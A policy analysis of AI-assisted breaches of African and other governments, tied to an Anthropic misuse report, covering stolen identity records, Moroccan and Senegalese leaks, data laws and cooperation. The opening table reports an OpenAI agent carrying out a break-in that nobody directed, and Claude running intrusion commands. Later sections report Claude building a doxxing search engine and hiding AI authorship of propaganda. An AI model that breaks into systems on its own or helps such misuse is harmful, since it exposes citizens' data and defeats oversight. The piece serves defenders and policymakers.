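| Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026 | An unknown person or small group | At least 20 security flaws across the agencies | Ran thousands of commands, with frequent prompts from a person | About 150 GB, including 195 million taxpayer records, according to Gambit | Anthropic confirmed the misuse of Claude; several agencies deny a breach |
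| Taiwan, July 2026 | An unknown operator, probably Chinese-speaking | Guessed passwords, exposed test pages and forged login tokens | Most steps, after people set the targets and goals | More than 2,500 personnel records and a user database, according to Dream | Taiwan's government confirmed the attack |
| Spain, reported September 2026 | An unidentified third party | A successful login, then a flaw in an application | Explored the application and found the flaw | Personal data changed and invoices accessed | The victim notified the regulator, which wants further analysis |
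| Australia, June 2026 | Nobody directed the break-in; OpenAI ran the agent | A flaw in a public reporting page, with no password needed | The whole break-in | Internal files and settings; no evidence of access to patient records | OpenAI and the Australian government |

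## What the stolen records can be used for

The stolen records would be most useful to a spy for identifying people and writing convincing phishing messages. A criminal could also use them for fraud. How well any of this would work depends on which details the records contain, and Anthropic does not say.

### What such records usually contain

A national identity record usually contains a person's full name, sex, date and place of birth, and a unique number. Many records also include an address, the parents' names, a photograph and identity card details, and some include fingerprints. A name and number alone are of limited use to a fraudster, but a fuller record might be enough to answer a bank's security questions.

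An entry in a commercial registry gives a company's name, registration number, legal form, address, line of business and managers. Some registries also record beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control a company or profit from it. The file behind the entry may include managers' home addresses and copies of their identity documents.

Much of the information in a company registry is often public. If the intruders took only that part, the figure of half a million companies makes the theft sound worse than it was. The theft would be more serious if they also took managers' identity numbers, which they could use to link the company data to the identity records.

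### Why identity numbers do lasting damage

People can change a leaked password in a minute, but they can't change their date of birth, and they usually keep the same identity number for life. Tax offices, hospitals, banks and employers all file records under that number, so replacing it would mean updating those records, and a thief could still use the old number to search earlier leaks. A new identity card normally has a new serial number but the same personal number.

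A thief can also use the number to match records from separate databases. Names are unreliable for this, particularly in North Africa, where people may write the same Arabic name in the Latin alphabet as Mohamed, Mohammed or Muhammad. If a tax record and a hospital bill carry the same number, a thief can be fairly sure they belong to the same person. A leak that is fairly harmless alone can therefore become harmful years later, when someone combines it with another.

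Linking government databases can save citizens from proving the same facts to every office, but it also makes a stolen identification number more useful. In September 2026, Senegal's data protection commission announced more work on linking the civil register to the identification systems of public services, according to Bassene (2026), in *Protection des données*.

### Fraud, phishing and espionage

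A criminal with someone else's identity details can try to open a bank account, take out a loan or register a SIM card in that person's name. A bank that compares the applicant's face with an official photograph is harder to fool than one that asks only for a number and a date of birth. A criminal can also use company data to pose as a supplier, quoting the correct registration number and asking a customer to pay into a new account.

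Stealing money this way doesn't fit an espionage group well, but spies also need phone numbers, accounts and servers that nobody can trace to them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, passed automated identity checks and saved the accounts for later operations. It doesn't say whose identities the bots used. GTG-20006 could use the North African identities for similar purposes, though there is no evidence that it has.

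Tailored phishing fits the group much better, since phishing was its main way into other organisations. An official is more likely to trust a message that gives his identity number or mentions a company he manages, because he would expect only the government to have both. A language model can use the stolen records to write each official a different message in good Arabic or French.

The records could also help an intelligence service identify people it knows little about. If it has the name and approximate age of someone who attended a meeting, an identity record might supply an address and the names of the person's parents. The service could then use the parents' names to find brothers and sisters, who may be easier to approach.

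A complete identity register would also help a service detect false identities, because an invented person would probably be missing from it. The 300,000 records taken here are too few for this. A match would still be useful, but a missing name would be almost no evidence that an identity is false.

The company data may be more useful because half a million entries could be most of a country's registry. An analyst with a full copy could list every firm that a minister's relatives manage, or find apparently unrelated importers that share an address. This is slow to do through public search pages, which often allow searches only by company name. However, people who want to hide their ownership often register companies in somebody else's name, so the registry would not show the real owner.

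### A search engine built by one hacktivist

Matching leaked files used to take a lot of labour because each file has its own layout and errors. Anthropic's report describes a French-speaking hacktivist, labelled GTG-50029, who used Claude to do much of this work in the spring of 2026. The result was a search engine called "fafsearch", which held tens of millions of rows of personal data.

Some of the data came from breaches carried out by other people and included national health identifiers and information from justice systems. The hacktivist combined it with files stolen from European political organisations and the companies that serve them. About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, were stolen from a platform for managing political campaigns. Other stolen files covered party donors, party members and student applicants, some of them children.

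The hacktivist then put the search engine on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides where sites are hosted. Visitors could search by name for people linked to the political movement the hacktivist opposed. "Faf" is French slang for someone on the far right, which suggests the movement was far-right, but Anthropic doesn't name it.

The search engine let a stranger find details such as a person's party membership, patient number and court case file in one place. Previously, a political party, a health service and a court might each have held one of these. People listed in it could not find out who had looked them up, or correct a record that belonged to someone else with the same name. Anthropic calls the case a "mass attack on privacy", but does not say how many people used the site or whether anyone listed came to harm.

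One person built the whole platform. A good programmer could have done this without AI, given enough time, so AI probably mainly saved labour. That saving still matters to people whose data is in old leaks. They may have been safe mainly because nobody had bothered to match the files. Criminals do similar work for money. Another French-speaking operator, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, made several French breaches searchable, including about 400,000 telecom records with bank account numbers.

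GTG-20006 had already combined datasets on hotel guests and could do the same with the North African records. A spy has no reason to publish the results, so the people in those records might never find out.

### Morocco's social security breach

Two other African breaches give a better idea of the consequences for the public. Nothing public ties either of them to the unnamed authority.

On 8 April 2025, a hacking group called Jabaroot published files from Morocco's National Social Security Fund, which administers pensions and insurance for private-sector workers. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *Data leak on Moroccan institutions increases political tensions with Algeria* (2025) that the leak included more than 53,000 files, covering nearly half a million companies and nearly 2 million employees. Resecurity, a security company, puts the number of employees at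 1,996,026 in *Cybercriminals attacked National Social Security Fund of Morocco*.

Biometric Update's *Sensitive PII of millions leaked in historic Moroccan data breach* puts the number of businesses at only about 40,000. This figure probably comes from Resecurity's estimate of how many companies report to the fund rather than a count of companies in the files. The higher figure is close to the one Anthropic gives for the North African authority, but the Moroccan leak happened eight months before the period Anthropic's report covers and came from a different kind of agency.

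The Moroccan files included names, national identity numbers, passport details, phone numbers, salaries and bank details. According to AP's *Hackers breach Morocco's social security database in an unprecedented cyberattack*, they also contained unverified financial data on executives of state-owned companies and people associated with the royal family's holding company. The fund confirmed the theft but said many documents were "misleading, inaccurate, or incomplete". Resecurity checked data with its clients and considered it valid. Both may be partly right, since a mostly genuine leak can include old or altered documents.

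Jabaroot described the attack as retaliation for the hijacking of an Algerian news agency's X account. Jabaroot gave the data away, so anyone could use it, including criminals. About two years earlier, the fund had warned the public about people who posed as its staff to get bank details. After the leak, an impostor could name the victim's employer and exact salary. Biometric Update reported later that month that nobody had formally notified the people affected.

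Leaks about property caused trouble for Moroccan politicians that July. Global Voices' *Cyber leaks and scandals rock Morocco’s political establishment* (2025) describes documents about a luxury property in Rabat that the justice minister, Abdellatif Ouahbi, had bought for up to 11 million dirhams. According to the documents, he gave it to his wife and declared its value as 1 million. An intelligence service with similar information could use it to pressure an official privately, and the threat would be more effective if nobody else had the documents.

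The fund later sought contractors for a security upgrade costing about $4.4 million, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco’s CNSS Launches $4.4M Cybersecurity Upgrade Following Major Data Breaches*. The article also mentions a second intrusion reported in September 2025.

### Senegal's identity card agency

In January 2026, intruders broke into Senegal's Directorate of File Automation (DAF), which manages identity cards and passports. Greig's *Senegal confirms breach of national ID card department after ransomware claims* describes an email from IRIS Corporation, the Malaysian company hired to make the country's new cards. The company said hackers had breached two servers on 19 January and stolen card personalisation data, the details that go on each person's card, from one of them.

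A ransomware gang called the Green Blood Group released the email with samples of the data. It claimed to have taken 139 gigabytes, including biometric data and immigration documents. allAfrica's *As Africa Rapidly Goes Digital, It Becomes a Prime Target for Hackers* and Biometric Update's *Senegal data breach disrupts national ID issuance* both give 139 terabytes, but gigabytes seem more plausible. The smaller figure is about 7 kilobytes for each of Senegal's 19.5 million residents, which is plenty for text but probably too little for everyone's photograph and fingerprints.

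The agency suspended its work, and IRIS cut network connections to Senegal's foreign missions and other offices. *National identity cards* (Cissé, 2026) reports that production of identity cards resumed only on 1 April. People who needed a first or replacement card therefore had to wait about two months. Anthropic reports no such disruption at the North African authority.

Senegalese officials have said repeatedly that the "integrity" of citizens' data is intact. In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data, and a thief can copy every record without altering any. Leral.net's *Cyberattaque à la DAF* (2026) reports that the agency's director, Ibrahima Dieng, went further in September, saying that the attack had not compromised the data at all. His claim is hard to reconcile with the email from IRIS or with what the gang published.

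The security expert Clément Domingo said that the published files included birth certificates and copies of identity cards. The Dakaractu article that reported this, excerpted in *Revue de presse* (2026), from Senegal's Ministry of Economy, also warned of a black market in such documents. A forger can do more with a copy of a birth certificate than with an identity number, because people use birth certificates to apply for other documents.

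Senegal says it has never paid a ransom, Bassene reports in *Cyberattaques*. The gang's leak site went offline around mid-February, according to WatchGuard's *The Green Blood Group*, but anyone who had already downloaded the files could keep them.

### When old data looks new

On 24 August 2026, Jabaroot said it had published data on 70,000 members of Morocco's police and intelligence services. The lists contained names, registration numbers, identity document references and bank details, according to The North Africa Post's *Moroccan police, domestic intelligence deny system hack*. Someone reading them could easily assume that the hackers had broken into an intelligence service.

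Three days later, the national police and the domestic intelligence agency denied any intrusion. Le360's *Le pôle DGSN-DGST dément formellement tout piratage de ses systèmes informatiques* reports that they said the data was old and came from insurance companies and bodies that provide social and health cover. They added that their security databases were not connected to open internet networks, and that forged documents and doctored photographs were also circulating.

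Other accounts partly support the agencies' denial of a breach, though the agencies had an obvious interest in denying one. The North Africa Journal's *Hackers Publish Names Tied to Morocco’s Police and Intelligence Services* (2026) reports that European services that examined the files consider the names genuine but dated. allAfrica's *Les données de 70 000 policiers et agents du renseignement divulguées* (2026) reports that former Moroccan intelligence staff judged the list at least partly authentic, and that the Moroccan site Médias24 called it a collection of previously leaked data. Where all the files came from is still disputed.

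If Médias24 is right, someone compiled the August list by searching older leaks for police and intelligence officers. Even an insurer's file with no secrets in it can identify an officer by naming their employer. A listed officer is in much the same danger whether the name came from the agency or from an insurer. GTG-20006 could similarly identify North African officials by combining the records it took with other leaks. Nobody has publicly linked the August list to that group or to the unnamed authority.

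Old records can also have more than one source. In January 2020, the news site Yabiladi revealed that the Moroccan social security fund's website gave unsecured access to data on 3.5 million policyholders, including identity numbers and bank details. The fund fixed the problem, and Yabiladi says policyholders suffered no consequences. But the same identity number could have been exposed on the website in 2020 and again in the files leaked in 2025, so finding it in a later leak would not by itself show where it came from.

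If the North African authority's records appear online, the publication date will be weak evidence of when someone stole them. The most recent entry in the files would be better evidence, because it must have been copied after it was created. The authority could then compare the files with its backups to find out which database they came from and roughly when they were copied.

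## African governments' defences and data laws

Karen Allen's analysis for the Institute for Security Studies cites an African Union estimate that about 45 African governments now use digital systems to deliver services. She expects their exposure to AI-assisted attacks to grow as they put more services online. She thinks regulation has not kept pace with AI, and that governments and companies are too slow to tell one another about attacks.

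Allen's other African examples involve surveillance and propaganda. In Mali, someone used Claude to profile opposition figures. In the Central African Republic, propagandists used Claude to remove formatting that might have revealed their material as AI-generated. In Kenya, a campaign used Claude to write fake grassroots posts before next year's elections. A more secure VPN login would not have prevented these uses, so they call for different policies from the breach.

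Her most detailed example of slow cooperation is South Africa. A decade ago its government promised a Cybersecurity Co-ordination Centre, which still doesn't exist. Companies have led the creation of a separate centre of excellence. Banks and government branches sometimes exchange warnings informally, but systematic sharing is slow. The informal warnings depend on personal contacts, so an agency may stop receiving them when one well-connected employee leaves.

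Allen recommends tighter safety controls on government systems and more intelligence sharing between governments and companies. Justin Hornsby, the technology executive she interviewed, also wants organisations to restrict access to data and strictly limit which AI models their staff use. Limits on staff use of AI would not have helped the North African authority, because the intruders used their own AI. Restricting access to data might have helped, although someone who controls the central account server can often override such restrictions.

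Allen also suggests that a Pentagon boycott of Anthropic may show that governments and technology companies are reluctant to work together. The boycott is weak evidence of this, because a government can refuse to buy a company's products and still act on its warnings.

### What the 55% figure counts

Allen's main statistic, that 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa were AI-enabled, comes from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). The figure appears to rest on survey answers rather than a review of individual cases, since the international police organisation surveyed its African members for the report and 36 countries replied.

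INTERPOL divides the 55% into "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". A single crime can't involve AI "occasionally", so the percentages are almost certainly shares of countries, grouped by how often their respondents saw AI in cybercrime. They also match whole numbers of countries, since 17 out of 36 is 47% and 3 out of 36 is 8%. The survey therefore seems to have found that 20 of the 36 countries saw AI at least occasionally. A country whose police suspected AI in one case out of 30 could have answered "occasionally".

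Allen repeated INTERPOL's mistake in good faith. INTERPOL's own report describes the result as a share of cases, and an August press release from INTERPOL (2026) said that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes".

It is also unclear what counts as AI involvement. The report says that AI was involved "in some capacity", which could cover anything from a scammer correcting his grammar with a chatbot to an agent breaking into a network. Police may also be unable to tell whether AI was used. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, so police could easily miss AI use or wrongly suspect it.

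The figure probably doesn't include North Africa. INTERPOL gives response rates for Central, East, Southern and West Africa, but none for the north. The smallest whole numbers of countries that fit those four rates are 5, 5, 11 and 15, which account for all 36 replies. INTERPOL also names South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria as the African countries with the most internet users, which is wrong if Egypt is included.

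The survey covers 2025, so it overlaps with the period of Anthropic's hacking cases by only a month. It was also about crime, and few police forces would record foreign espionage in their cybercrime statistics. The 55% figure is therefore almost no help in judging the risk to a North African government.

INTERPOL's figure for reported financial losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, but the rise could partly reflect better reporting. INTERPOL also estimates that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage in Africa in 2025. The large gap between reported losses and estimated damage is plausible, because 89% of respondents said that underreporting was a problem.

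### Data protection law in North Africa

Data protection laws govern what organisations may do with information about people and usually create a regulator to enforce them. Some also require organisations to report breaches to the regulator, the people affected, or both. The authority's obligations depend on which country it belongs to, and the laws of Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt differed considerably in 2025.

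Egypt had the clearest reporting duty. Its 2020 law requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, and gives it three more working days to tell the people affected. The law exempts national security bodies. The government issued the detailed regulations only in late 2025 and allowed a year for compliance, so the duty may have had little force when the North African breach took place.

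Algeria's 2018 data protection law applies to public bodies as well as companies, and a 2025 amendment added a broader duty to report breaches to the regulator. Morocco's 2009 data protection law also applies to public bodies, except for data held for defence or state security, but it contains no general duty to report breaches. A separate 2020 law requires Moroccan state bodies to report security incidents to the national cybersecurity authority, so officials can learn of a theft without anyone telling the people whose records were stolen.

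Tunisia's 2004 data protection law exempts public bodies from many of its provisions and has no general duty to report breaches. Libya had no general data protection law in 2025. "North African" could also refer to a country outside these five, because the African Union includes Mauritania in the region and the United Nations includes Sudan.

INTERPOL says that only Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius require disclosure within 72 hours, and that Ghana requires it within 24. The list omits Egypt's rule, which is another sign that the report is unreliable on North Africa.

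### What the law can do when nobody names the victim

The time limit for reporting a breach usually starts when an organisation learns of it. If the authority never noticed the intruders and nobody warned it, it may not have missed any deadline. The duty to report normally falls on the organisation that holds the records, so these laws would not generally make Anthropic responsible for telling the people affected.

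The authority may have told a regulator privately, so the lack of a public announcement doesn't show that it broke the law. But it probably hasn't notified the people affected, whether or not it was supposed to. If 300,000 people had received a letter or text message about stolen identity records, some of them would have told a journalist or posted about it online.

A government might also argue that espionage is a national security matter and so exempt from the usual rules. It could have a legitimate reason to delay an announcement, such as watching the intruders before shutting them out, but that reason weakens with time. People could be more careful about calls and messages that quote their identity numbers, but only if they know about the theft.

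Without waiting for Anthropic to name the country, each regulator in the region could ask its government's technology authority whether it has searched its logs for the indicators Anthropic published. This would take only a few emails and some days of staff time.

Data protection laws would probably cover only part of what the intruders took. They protect people rather than companies, so they would normally cover the home addresses and identity numbers of a company's managers, but not the company's registration number or line of business.

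### The Malabo Convention and other treaties

In 2014, the African Union adopted a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. The Malabo Convention needed 15 ratifications and took effect only in June 2023, according to Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026). It binds only the states that ratify it, and none of the five North African countries compared here was among the first 15 to do so, although Mauritania was.

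States that ratify the convention agree to pass a data protection law, create an independent regulator, adopt a national cybersecurity policy and make attacks on computer systems a crime. The convention requires organisations to keep personal data secure, but it imposes no general duty to report a breach. Ratification alone would therefore not have guaranteed a warning to the people whose records were stolen in North Africa.

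Other treaties deal with investigating crimes. INTERPOL counts 13 African countries that have ratified the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. Morocco joined it in 2018 and signed an additional protocol on electronic evidence in 2022. By the time INTERPOL wrote its report, 21 African countries had signed a new United Nations convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

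These treaties are meant to help police obtain evidence held abroad. Because Anthropic is an American company, a government that believed it was the victim might ask the US authorities to help it get Anthropic's records of the attack. It would have much less chance of arresting the intruders if they work for the Russian state, since Russia would be unlikely to hand them over.

### How African governments share warnings

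In INTERPOL's survey, 72% of respondents complained of slow data exchange between agencies, and 89% called the difficulty of cooperating across borders the greatest barrier to successful investigations. National computer emergency response teams cooperate well in East Africa but much less in Central Africa.

INTERPOL also found that 44% of countries reported an improvement in cooperation with private companies, down from 89% in earlier assessments. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that cooperation got worse, because some countries may have improved earlier and then stayed at the same level.

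Operation Ramz is a better guide to cooperation in North Africa. INTERPOL coordinated this campaign against phishing, malware and online scams across 13 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. INTERPOL's *201 arrests in first-of-its-kind cybercrime operation in MENA region* lists Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt among the participants. Cyber Daily's *Operation Ramz* (2026) reports that the police had almost 8,000 pieces of intelligence.

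The Hacker News' *INTERPOL Operation Ramz Disrupts MENA* (2026) reports that the security company Group-IB supplied information on more than 5,000 compromised accounts, some associated with government infrastructure. A warning of this kind could have prevented the North African breach, because the authority could have changed the password for its stolen VPN login and checked whether anyone had used it. There is no public evidence that this login was among the compromised accounts, or that GTG-20006 had stolen it by the time Group-IB supplied its information.

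Ramz shows that governments in the region can receive warnings from private companies through INTERPOL. Morocco and Algeria both took part, though they broke off diplomatic relations in 2021. Sharing information about spies is harder than sharing it about scammers, because a government may not want its neighbours to know what it lost or how it found out.

African governments have also tried to build permanent channels for cooperation on cybersecurity. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) describes a cybersecurity centre in Lomé, Togo, created with the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa to detect threats and share intelligence with governments, police and security agencies across the continent. At a summit in March 2022, governments endorsed the Lomé Declaration on cybersecurity and cybercrime, which was meant to encourage more countries to ratify the Malabo Convention.

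INTERPOL now recommends a round-the-clock contact network, a central portal for reporting cybercrime and a regional protocol for quickly sharing indicators of compromise. The protocol would be the most useful against a group like GTG-20006, because one government could warn others before the group reached them. But South Africa's missing centre is a good reason to doubt new institutions until they have staff and a budget.

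### Whether basic security matters more than new rules

Skweyiya-Gushu thinks Africa already has enough legal frameworks and that its institutions need to work together better under pressure. He accepts that investigators still need lawful powers and admissible evidence, but he would judge cooperation by what institutions accomplish rather than by how many agreements they sign.

He points to Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which police from 18 African countries and the UK made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million between June and August 2025. INTERPOL's 2026 report lists 120 arrests for the same operation and dates it to early 2025. The larger figure seems more likely because it comes from INTERPOL's announcement at the time. Arrests are a better measure of success against fraud than against espionage.

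His most useful proposal is a regular continental exercise based on Locked Shields, a NATO-linked event in which about 4,000 people from 41 countries defended simulated systems in 2026. He suggests an attack on a government identity system as one scenario. Officials could find out before a real attack who is authorised to shut down a VPN at night, how long it takes to reset every password, and who is responsible for telling the public.

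A speaker quoted by CIO Africa complains that vendors exploit excitement about AI to charge large sums, when organisations can prevent much of the harm with basic security measures, which he calls "fundamental things that aren't very expensive". In *AI security risk in Africa*, Timcke blames weak and uneven digital infrastructure for the continent's vulnerability to AI-powered threats.

INTERPOL's evidence mostly supports this view. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, found more than 6,000 exploitable vulnerabilities across Africa in 2025. Attackers' most frequent targets included outdated routers and VPNs with publicly known flaws. In Namibia, intruders exposed about 500,000 records from the national telecoms company. INTERPOL blames the breach in one passage on an administrative portal left open to the internet and in another on unpatched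 software, but both are basic failures.

Staffing is a harder problem. Only 17% of the countries surveyed have police cybercrime units with more than 100 people, and many units have fewer than ten. These units mainly investigate after an attack. For the wider workforce, Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, cites 2023 estimates of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria, 57,269 in South Africa and 482,985 in the United States. Relative to population, South Africa had roughly two-thirds as many as the US but Nigeria had only about one-fortieth, so an average for the whole continent would be a poor guide to any particular government.

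Neglecting cybersecurity can disrupt public services as well as expose data. allAfrica's *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build* (2026) describes a June 2024 ransomware attack on South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service that made patient records inaccessible and forced hospitals to cancel surgeries. Its writer, Amged Shwehdy, argues that governments should treat cybersecurity as infrastructure. This would mean paying for upkeep every year, which is less politically attractive than launching a new online service.

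Gorsky replies, in effect, that governments can't build up their defences quickly enough. He argues that AI-assisted attacks are improving over months, while training people and building data centres takes years. Long-term plans may be worthwhile, but he thinks offering them as an answer to the immediate danger is evasive. He wants African governments to join existing intelligence-sharing arrangements, adopt governance frameworks that European institutions have already written, and negotiate partnerships with the leading AI companies.

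He is particularly concerned that Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model for defensive work but included no African government, company or university. He expects comparable models to become available without such restrictions within 6 to 12 months. His concern is reasonable, since attackers would then have tools that African defenders had been unable to prepare for. But GTG-20006 used less capable Claude models, so lack of access to Mythos probably does not explain why the North African authority was exposed.

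Gorsky is right that a country can't train thousands of specialists in a few months, but basic security doesn't always take that long. An agency with the money and authority could require security keys for remote access within weeks, but adopting a European framework could give a government another good document without changing its old VPN. Skweyiya-Gushu makes the same complaint about treaties.

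Governments could, however, require AI companies to warn victims promptly when they discover that someone has used their models to break in, which might have helped in this case. A single African country might struggle to impose this on an American company, but the African Union or a group of large customers would have more influence. The rule would need to specify whom to contact, so that a warning doesn't end up in the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's did in Australia.
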